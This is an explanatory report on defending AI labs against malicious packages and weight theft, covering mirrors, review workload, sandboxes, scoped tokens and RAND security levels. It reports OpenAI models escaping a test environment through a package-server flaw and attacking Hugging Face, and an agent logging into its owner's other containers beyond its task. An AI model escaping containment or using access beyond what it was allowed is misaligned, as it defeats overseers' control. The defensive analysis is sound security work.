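A company's mirror may do better or worse than these public ones, but it can also keep malicious packages after the registry deletes them. After attackers hijacked the JavaScript packages chalk and debug in 2025, Sonatype warned customers in *Handling Stale npm Metadata in Nexus Repository After Registry Package Deletions* that their servers might have cached the malicious versions. Administrators had to delete the files themselves. Even then, a server could still list the deleted versions, which might lead an administrator to think the clean-up had failed.

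Some servers update their block rules automatically. Posit's *Package Security* describes a server for R and Python packages that can block those with known vulnerabilities. The server synchronises with OSV, a public vulnerability database, every ten minutes but does no scanning of its own, so it can't block a vulnerable or malicious package until someone else has found and listed it. A waiting period for new releases covers those first hours.

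### Approved names and later versions

Most malware on PyPI arrives in new packages, according to PyPI (2026), and a review of package names can catch those, but not a hijacked release of an approved package. A reviewer would have been right to approve LiteLLM in February, but on a server whose allowlist contains only package names, that approval would also have covered the malware released in March.

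*Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* recommends a mirror that serves only vetted package versions. Someone must then approve or reject every update, including security fixes, so the work grows with the number of packages in use rather than the number of new requests. It takes less work to approve each package name once and let later versions through automatically after a waiting period and a malware scan, but this gives up some protection against malware that goes undetected for longer than the wait.

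### Ways around the server

The first of the three ideas behind Microsoft's *Secure Supply Chain Consumption Framework (S2C2F)*, a framework for using open-source code safely, is to control everything that comes in. A package server controls only one of the ways code can enter a lab. A researcher can still clone a Git repository, pull a container image, download a wheel in a browser, or copy a colleague's environment from shared storage. Conda needs its own settings, and so does PyTorch's index if the lab wants builds for particular CUDA versions.

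People are more likely to use these routes if approval takes days. A cloned repository may install its dependencies through the server, but the server doesn't check or log the repository's own code. A slow review can therefore make a lab less safe than a faster review with lower standards would. Microsoft's *Maturity model implementation guide* asks organisations to audit whether developers use the approved route. A lab could do this by comparing the packages installed on its machines with the server's log.

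Operators of secure research environments raised a different objection in the RSE TRE Community's *Safety and security of Python and R package import into TREs* (2023). They pointed out that a user who can't import a malicious package could write the same code inside the environment. This is a serious problem for environments that must also protect data from their own users, but it matters much less for dependency attacks, where the researcher is the victim and does not intend to write malicious code.

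### Attacks on the server itself

An internal mirror has to reach the internet on behalf of machines that can't, so it can give software on those machines a way out. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped through such a server during a test of their hacking skills, then attacked Hugging Face. According to OpenAI (2026), the test environment had no direct internet access and could only install packages through an internal server running JFrog's Artifactory. The models found a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory and used it to break out, then moved through OpenAI's research environment until they reached a machine with internet access.

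Criminals soon exploited another Artifactory flaw, CVE-2026-82329. The Stack reports that it let anyone who could connect to the server create an administrator token without an account. The US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on 2 September, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *JFrog security advisory (AV26-867)* (2026).

An administrator of the package server could replace an approved package with a malicious one for every machine in the organisation. Sometimes a package alone can start such an attack. GitHub's *Attacks on Maven proxy repositories* showed that specially made Java packages could take control of Nexus and Artifactory servers, or alter other packages stored there. In August 2026, JFrog disclosed a flaw in how Artifactory verified cached packages, recorded as CVE-2026-69105 in the CVE Program's *Potential package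 cache integrity issue in JFrog Artifactory* (2026).

Hash pinning still helps if someone tampers with a package on the mirror, because the hash in a lock file made before the tampering will not match the altered package. The mirror server also needs prompt updates and as few other connections as possible. An intruder could also steal any private packages the lab stores on the same server.

### How much work the reviews take

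The weekly review time is the number of packages multiplied by the share that automatic checks do not clear and by the minutes each manual review takes. The best available figures for the share and the minutes come from a case study that the security vendor Socket published about its customer Anthropic, so the source has a commercial interest in them. In the case study, Anthropic engineer Ziyad Edher says that reviewing each dependency by hand took 15 minutes and that the team reviewed five to ten a day. Socket says its product automated 95% of these reviews and saved security engineers more than five hours a week.

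The figures are consistent with each other. Five to ten reviews a day take 6 to 12.5 hours over a five-day week, and 95% of the lower figure is just under six hours. Socket does not report how many malicious packages were caught or missed, so the case study is evidence that automation saved time but hardly any evidence that it kept malware out.

The table describes a hypothetical lab whose researchers request 50 new packages a week, each of which brings in four dependencies the lab has not approved. The lab already uses 400 packages that each publish a new version once a month. Each manual review takes 15 minutes.

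| What the lab reviews | Packages a week | Everything by hand | 80% cleared automatically | 95% cleared automatically |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requested packages | 50 | 12.5 hours | 2.5 hours | 0.6 hours |
| Requested packages and their new dependencies | 250 | 62.5 hours | 12.5 hours | 3.1 hours |
| All of these, and new versions of approved packages | 342 | 85.5 hours | 17.1 hours | 4.3 hours |

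Without automation, the strictest policy would occupy two people full time. If automated checks clear 95% of packages, reviewing the rest takes little staff time, but researchers may still notice the delays. Each request in this example covers five packages, and the installation has to wait if any of them needs manual review. If packages are flagged independently at random, that happens to 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, of requests. So 11 or 12 researchers a week would wait for a reviewer, and one who asks on Friday evening might wait until Monday.

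It is also unclear how much a reviewer can find in 15 minutes, which is enough time to notice a misspelled name or a publisher who joined last week, but not to read a large library. Edher thinks that by "the seventh dependency of the day", Socket is probably much better at reviewing than he is.

In Anthropic's own, broader account, *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, deputy chief information security officer Clinton names poisoned dependencies among the threats the company designs against. Clinton says that its coding agents work on remote machines that can connect only to approved addresses. Automated reviewers approve some code changes, the company logs their reasons, and people check a sample weighted towards the riskier changes. A lab could sample automatic package approvals in the same way to find out how often they are wrong. Clinton gives no figures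 for package reviews, so the 95% figure still comes from the vendor alone.

Requests to add packages to the allowlist are probably increasing. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) warns that AI coding tools add outside dependencies faster than teams can review them. An agent may also try several packages in an hour and keep only one, which makes it impractical to review each package by hand.

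Research suffers more from delay than most software development does. *Design choices* cautions that a long delay makes a mirror less useful because researchers often adopt new packages early. After its models escaped in July, OpenAI tightened its infrastructure settings and accepted slower research while it fixed the flaws. Labs can limit the slowdown by using the strictest rules only where the data or credentials justify them, as the Data Safe Haven does with its tiers. In 2023, some secure environments blocked R's public package collection entirely, while others allowed it. Their operators wanted to build a shared allowlist, which would save each of them from reviewing the same common packages.

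### OpenAI's unfinished rollout

The two OpenAI devices infected in the TanStack attack had not yet received the package controls that the company was rolling out after the Axios attack 41 days earlier. According to OpenAI, the controls included waiting periods and software that checks where new packages come from.

The waiting period, rather than a provenance check, would probably have stopped the malicious TanStack packages, because they had valid attestations. Socket's *ai-shield-anthropic* page has a notice about ten malicious versions of another JavaScript package from the same campaign, all with valid provenance. Checking provenance would have been more useful against the Axios attack, where Datadog Security Labs found that the recorded publisher changed from GitHub Actions in the clean release to a user account in the malicious one. A one-day waiting period would have stopped that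 attack too.

A partial rollout reduces the expected number of infections much more than it reduces the chance of having any. With no controls, a company with 2,000 devices, each with a 1.5% chance of installing a given malicious release, should expect 30 infections. If 95% of the devices have a waiting period, the expected number falls to 1.5, but the chance of at least one infection is still about 78%. It therefore makes sense to start with the machines whose credentials are most valuable to an attacker.

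OpenAI describes the waiting period as part of its package manager settings, which each device had to receive. A shared server could have applied the same rule to all devices at once, but only after the company had directed every device to the server and blocked other ways to download packages, including for people working from home.

### Published guidance and the evidence for it

*S2C2F*, now developed by OpenSSF, is the most detailed guidance on taking in open-source packages. OpenSSF's *Secure Supply Chain Consumption Framework (S2C2F) Project* says the framework's design is based on known attack methods. Microsoft's implementation guide sorts 25 requirements into four levels and recommends aiming for level 3. Level 1 includes keeping local copies of packages. Level 3 adds malware scans, blocklists and a curated package source, and level 4 adds rebuilding packages from source code.

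Automatic updates are a second-level requirement, so an organisation that works through the levels in order could start installing new releases automatically before it scans them for malware. The 25 requirements also don't include a waiting period for new releases, which Valadon calls one of the two policies that "do the real work". ENISA's advisory mentions delaying new versions, for example by seven days, but labels this "optional and situational".

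Valadon has the better evidence on this point, from GitHub's review of past attacks. The sources on allowlists and manual review mostly offer advice. ENISA revised its advisory after 15 outside contributions, and its recommendations are sensible, but neither the advisory nor Microsoft's guide reports how many infections its recommendations prevent. OpenSSF quotes Mark Russinovich, the chief technology officer of Microsoft's cloud business, as having seen "massive success" with the framework, but Microsoft created the framework and his testimonial includes no figures.

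Practitioner research has not filled the gap. *S3C2 Summit 2025-09* (2026) reports a discussion among ten practitioners from eight organisations, on subjects that included choosing components and securing build systems. A discussion like this can show which controls people find workable, but it is far too small to compare infection rates. Package server logs could provide better evidence by showing how many releases a rule held back and how many of those later turned out to be malicious.

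## Separating experimental code from credentials and weights

A lab can use mirrors, lock files and waiting periods and still install malware through one forgotten machine or one undetected backdoor. The remaining defence is to assume that some malicious package will run and to limit what it can steal or reach. This requires keeping new code away from long-lived credentials and model weights. On an ordinary research machine, new code has access to both.

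### Disposable sandboxes and separate identities

A sandbox for untrusted code is a temporary machine that starts from a clean image, runs one experiment and is then deleted. It does not contain the researcher's home directory. The researcher copies in the experiment's code, installs packages through the lab's package server, and gives the sandbox read-only access to the data it needs. Deleting the sandbox removes any startup file or background service that malware installed there. A virtual machine is safer than an ordinary container, because flaws in GPU software have allowed code to escape from containers.

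Files that leave the sandbox can be dangerous too. Malware could save a checkpoint as a pickle file that runs code when the researcher opens it on a laptop. It could also add a settings file to the code repository that starts a program when someone opens the project, as the tensorlake malware did. It is safer to copy only safetensors files, plain tables and logs out of the sandbox, and to review any changed code. A sandbox also does not prevent malware from falsifying the experiment's results.

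On many clusters, an experiment runs under the researcher's own account and can open every checkpoint the researcher can. A lab can instead give each project an account that can only read one dataset and write to one output folder, and keep finished weights in storage that project accounts cannot open. This separation fails if the project's account can submit jobs under an account with more access, or if someone leaves a copy of the weights elsewhere. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) lists leftover training checkpoints and researchers' temporary copies among the ways an attacker could get weights without access to a well-guarded main copy.

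### Short-lived tokens and keys that malware cannot copy

The project's account still needs a credential to read its data. A token broker, a service outside the sandbox, can issue one for each job. When a job starts, the cluster identifies the job's project to the broker. The broker looks up that project's permissions and issues a token that, for example, allows the job to read one dataset for an hour. The storage service checks the token's signature, expiry time and permissions on every request.

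Grafana Labs adopted a broker after an attacker used the one stolen credential the company had failed to replace in May 2026. It froze all non-critical code changes and lifted the freeze on each repository only after that repository had switched to short-lived, narrowly scoped tokens.

A training job may run for weeks, so it has to request a new token from the broker before the old one expires. Malware inside the job can do the same, so short token lifetimes give little protection until someone stops the job. They do make clean-up much easier, because responders can stop the job and wait an hour for its tokens to expire instead of finding and revoking every key it could read.

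Researchers also need a lasting way to prove who they are, such as a hardware-bound key, which is a private key stored in a USB security key or a chip in the laptop. The login server sends a random challenge and the device signs it without releasing the key, so malware cannot copy the key. Malware may still be able to request a signature if the device doesn't require a touch, and it can copy the session token that a program saves after login. RAND therefore suggests asking for the hardware key at every sensitive action, or whenever about a minute has passed since the last check.

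Hardware can protect software signing keys in the same way. After the TanStack attack exposed OpenAI's signing certificates, the company re-signed all its applications and told Mac users to update by 12 June 2026, because older versions might stop working. Malware could not have copied the private keys if they had been in hardware that signs files but never exports keys.

### Limiting what can leave the sandbox

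By default, a sandbox should be able to connect only to the services the experiment needs, such as the package server and the dataset's storage. This restriction has to cover DNS, because malware can send files out through ordinary name lookups, as torchtriton did. The sandbox's DNS server should answer queries for approved names and not forward any other queries. The firewall should also block the cloud provider's metadata service, which can hand out the machine's credentials.

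Stolen data can also leave through an approved address. The Trivy malware's fallback was to upload data to a public GitHub repository, which a firewall that allowed GitHub would have let through. Keeping GitHub tokens out of the sandbox stops uploads that rely on stolen tokens, but an attacker could include their own token in the malware. It is better to copy the code in beforehand and block GitHub. Cloud storage has the same weakness because an attacker can rent space from the lab's own provider. The firewall rule therefore has to be limited to the lab's storage locations, not just the provider's address.

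### The same malware on a laptop and in a sandbox

Suppose a researcher wants to try the code from a new paper, and one of its dependencies contains a credential stealer like the one in Microsoft's Agent Framework. Running the code on the researcher's laptop would expose a standing cloud key that can read all the lab's storage, whereas running it in a sandbox would expose a one-hour token for a single dataset.

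| What the attacker wants | From the laptop | From the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud access | A key to all the lab's storage, including checkpoints, until someone revokes it | Read access to one dataset for up to an hour |
| Login to other machines | The SSH key for the cluster | Nothing |
| Source code | Every private repository the researcher can open | The code of this experiment |
| Hugging Face account | Private models, and the power to replace them | Nothing |
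| Paid use of AI models | The researcher's API keys | Nothing |
| A way to send data out | Any web address | Only the package server and the dataset's storage, unless the malware finds a gap |
| Access after the machine is wiped | Every stolen key still works | None, once the token expires |

In the sandbox, the token's narrow scope protects the weights far more than its short lifetime does. If the stealer found a gap in the firewall and sent the token out, an attacker with a 10-gigabit connection could copy up to 4.5 terabytes in an hour, more than twice the size of a trillion-parameter model. The weights are safe because the token does not grant access to them. Expiry helps mainly against attackers who wait before using stolen credentials. The October 2026 LiteLLM attacker was testing stolen cloud logins about four and a half hours after the release, by which time any one-hour token stolen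 in the first three and a half hours would have expired.

The researcher could still lose the dataset, which is serious if it contains patient records or unpublished training data. A first run on public or made-up data would avoid this.

### Coding agents

Coding agents make this separation difficult because they install packages and use credentials in the same session. An agent may need one token to propose code changes, another to call a language model and a third to start jobs. If the agent installs a credential stealer, the malware can read all of them. The October 2026 attack on LiteLLM spread through a GitHub token that the company's agent system held.

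One solution is to keep the credentials outside the agent's sandbox. The agent sends its requests to a proxy, which adds the key and forwards them. Malware in the sandbox can use the proxy while the session lasts but can't steal the key. The proxy can also restrict what the agent does, for instance by letting it open pull requests in one repository but not merge them.

An agent with its owner's full permissions can access more than its task requires, even without malware. OpenAI describes a model that noticed a missing resource during a replay of internal tasks and, without good reason, logged in to its owner's other containers. It also tried to log in to other employees' containers but failed. Access controls between employees limited the agent's reach, and separate permissions for the agent could have limited its reach further.

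### Using weights without copying the files

Some research, such as training a large model further or studying how it works, requires the model's weights. RAND describes three ways a lab can put the weights behind a service that performs these tasks without handing over the files.

In the first, the service offers only a few functions that the security team has checked. For ordinary use, one function takes text and returns text. For further training, one function runs the model forwards on the researcher's input, and another sends error signals back through it. The checks need care, because even a function that returns only one weight at a time would let a program collect all of them through repeated calls.

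The second design lets researchers run any code next to the weights but caps the total output, for instance at 1% of the weights' size per year. A malicious package could then read every weight but could not send them out fast enough to be useful. RAND advises assuming that a thief would settle for a compressed copy with four bits per weight. For a trillion-parameter model, that copy would be 500 gigabytes. At RAND's example limit of 400 kilobytes an hour, sending it out would take about 143 years.

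RAND also suggests personal quotas of one gigabyte a month for up to 50 accounts. One account would need almost 42 years to copy the same model. Malware that controlled all 50 could finish in ten months, so the lab also needs a cap on the accounts' combined total. Neither limit would stop malware that steals credentials, because an SSH key is only a few kilobytes.

In the third design, researchers work freely with the weights in a guarded room whose computers have no outside connections, and nobody may carry electronic devices in or out.

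These services protect the model's files but don't prevent unauthorized use of the model. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a commentary on AI companies' security, mentions a reported breach in April 2026 in which outsiders reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access. Such a breach is less serious than losing the weights, because a company can cut off access to a service but cannot recall a copied file.

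### Five levels of security for weights

For its 2024 report, RAND interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at leading AI companies. The report identifies 38 ways to steal weights and defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the kind of attacker each should stop. Each level includes everything in the levels below it. The table lists some of the controls.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Outside software | Access to weights |
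|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Check its reputation before adopting it | Limited to relevant staff, and logged |
| SL2 | Professionals making untargeted or moderate efforts | Review suppliers' security | Weights on servers only, never laptops; hardware keys for login |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Keep an inventory of everything installed | Only through interfaces that make copying hard |
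| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | Run only reviewed applications, with records of how they were built | Separate storage, with output limited by hardware |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Use only software built in-house or from an extremely reliable source | A completely isolated network, or special hardware that cannot output the weights |

RAND cites the torchtriton attack as an example of a deliberate compromise of the machine learning supply chain. It argues that the fast pace of machine learning has left the field's basic tools less secure than most software engineers expect. The experts disagreed widely about how feasible supply chain attacks are.

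Most of the package attacks of 2025 and 2026 were untargeted, which is the kind SL2 is meant to stop. But reviewing suppliers would have done little to keep out a hijacked release of LiteLLM at a lab that already used the library. SL2 would have helped mainly by keeping weights off the infected laptop. The SL4 rule of running only reviewed applications is much stronger, but RAND expects that popular machine learning platforms would fail a strict review because they have so many dependencies. A lab would have to work hard to secure them or build its own.

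At SL4, RAND also proposes a delay of at least 24 hours before changes to the code that guards the weights take effect, so that an attacker with several employees' devices cannot propose and approve a change overnight. This control fits the 2026 attacks well, since the LiteLLM attacker did something similar with two engineers' tokens. One SL3 rule conflicts with a three-day waiting period because it requires staff to install critical security updates on their devices within two days. A lab that follows both needs an exception for security fixes.

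### Work on the highest level since 2024

RAND concluded in 2024 that Security Level 5 (SL5) was not yet achievable. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo has since called for a national effort to reach it. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. It published a first draft of a standard in March 2026.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes a network with no outside connection. Inside it, smaller "weight enclaves" contain as little software as possible and run only code that the company has tested and signed. Experiments conducted by AI models run elsewhere on the network, so their code never shares an enclave with the weights. If a hijacked package passed the tests, the company would sign it and it would run next to the weights. A physical limit on each enclave's outgoing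 bandwidth is meant to prevent theft of the weights even then.

Isolated networks can still be penetrated. RAND cites a count of 17 malware families that reached such networks through USB devices over 15 years. One of its experts said secret government networks made unintended outside connections about 300 times a year.

The draft's acknowledgements list security chiefs and staff from OpenAI and Anthropic, with a note that this does not imply their endorsement. The list is evidence that people at these companies take the problem seriously, but it does not show that the companies have adopted the standard. Some of the necessary hardware is also missing. Thiergart and colleagues point out that Nvidia's Blackwell chips cannot protect the memory that holds the weights without relying on the host's processor.

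Isolating the weights also does not protect a company's methods. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) explains that these methods are spread across source code, documents, conversations and people's memories, and identifies 44 ways to steal them. The thieves who attacked OpenAI and Mistral in May 2026 reached code repositories, which a weight enclave would not have protected.

### What AI developers publish about their own controls

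OpenAI announced changes after its models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. SecurityWeek reports that jobs running untrusted or model-written code must now use stronger sandboxes, and that breaking into one job should not be enough to reach the internet or internal networks. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the company also removed vulnerable shared services from its research environments and reduced standing privileges, which are access rights that stay active even when nobody needs them.

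Campbell's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (2026) reports that the company went further in October and disconnected its frontier training from the internet. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* adds that the company used its strongest models to attack the new boundaries. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out its controls from training to public release. In its summary of the part on research, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that training has no live internet access, that a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and that staff can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order.

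OpenAI designed these controls to contain its models, but they would also keep a credential stealer in a training job from contacting its server. Packages still have to enter the offline environment, and a malicious one could damage a training run without a network connection. The controls for training don't cover employees' ordinary devices, where the malicious TanStack packages ran.

All of this is OpenAI's own account, as is the governance framework that OpenAI (2026) published in May to explain how its practices align with Californian and EU law. RAND's levels can't be used to establish whether a company is secure either, because RAND offers them as guidance and nobody certifies companies against them. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading companies at roughly SL3, but this is a commentator's estimate. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights published by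 the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker says that companies' levels are not public and that researchers' laptops sometimes still hold weights. A company where that happens does not meet even SL2.

Mandiant's review of Grafana Labs' logs is better evidence because it came from outside the company. But it covered a single incident and does not show that the company's new controls will stop the next one.

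### Does isolation slow research too much?

Researchers have good reasons to dislike these restrictions. Debugging often means installing a new tool to inspect whatever seems wrong, and RAND acknowledges that popular debugging and interpretability software, as normally used, satisfies none of its three designs for weight access. RAND's experts disagreed most about the controls that reduce productivity the most. Some thought weights could not be secure unless only a few dozen people had access, while others called cutting access that far unnecessary or impractical. Some considered output limits very useful and almost no hindrance, while others considered them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work.

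Researchers can do much of their daily work outside the strictest rules. RAND's research controls mainly concern large trained models, and many bugs also appear in small models that are not worth stealing. A researcher can install any debugging tool in a sandbox with a small model, then move the corrected code to the guarded system. The main difficulty is with bugs that appear only at full scale, because the researcher has to find them through a narrow interface or in the isolated room.

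Large datasets are easier to handle because each new sandbox can read them from shared storage over a read-only connection. The experiment can then start at once, whereas copying ten terabytes into every sandbox would take over two hours at 10 gigabits per second.

Jobs that run on many machines need fast connections between them, so a boundary around each machine would be impractical. The lab can instead put the boundary around the whole job, so that the machines inside communicate freely with each other but with nothing else. RAND's SL4 allows a protected area as large as a data centre.

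Training across several sites has no such easy answer. The sites have to exchange updates to the weights, and a full set of updates for a trillion-parameter model, at two bytes per parameter, is two terabytes, as large as the weights themselves. A limit that keeps the weights from leaving a building therefore blocks these exchanges. Thiergart and colleagues concede that such training may be infeasible under their draft. Their only suggestion, which they call speculative, is to carry the updates between sites once a day on encrypted drives.
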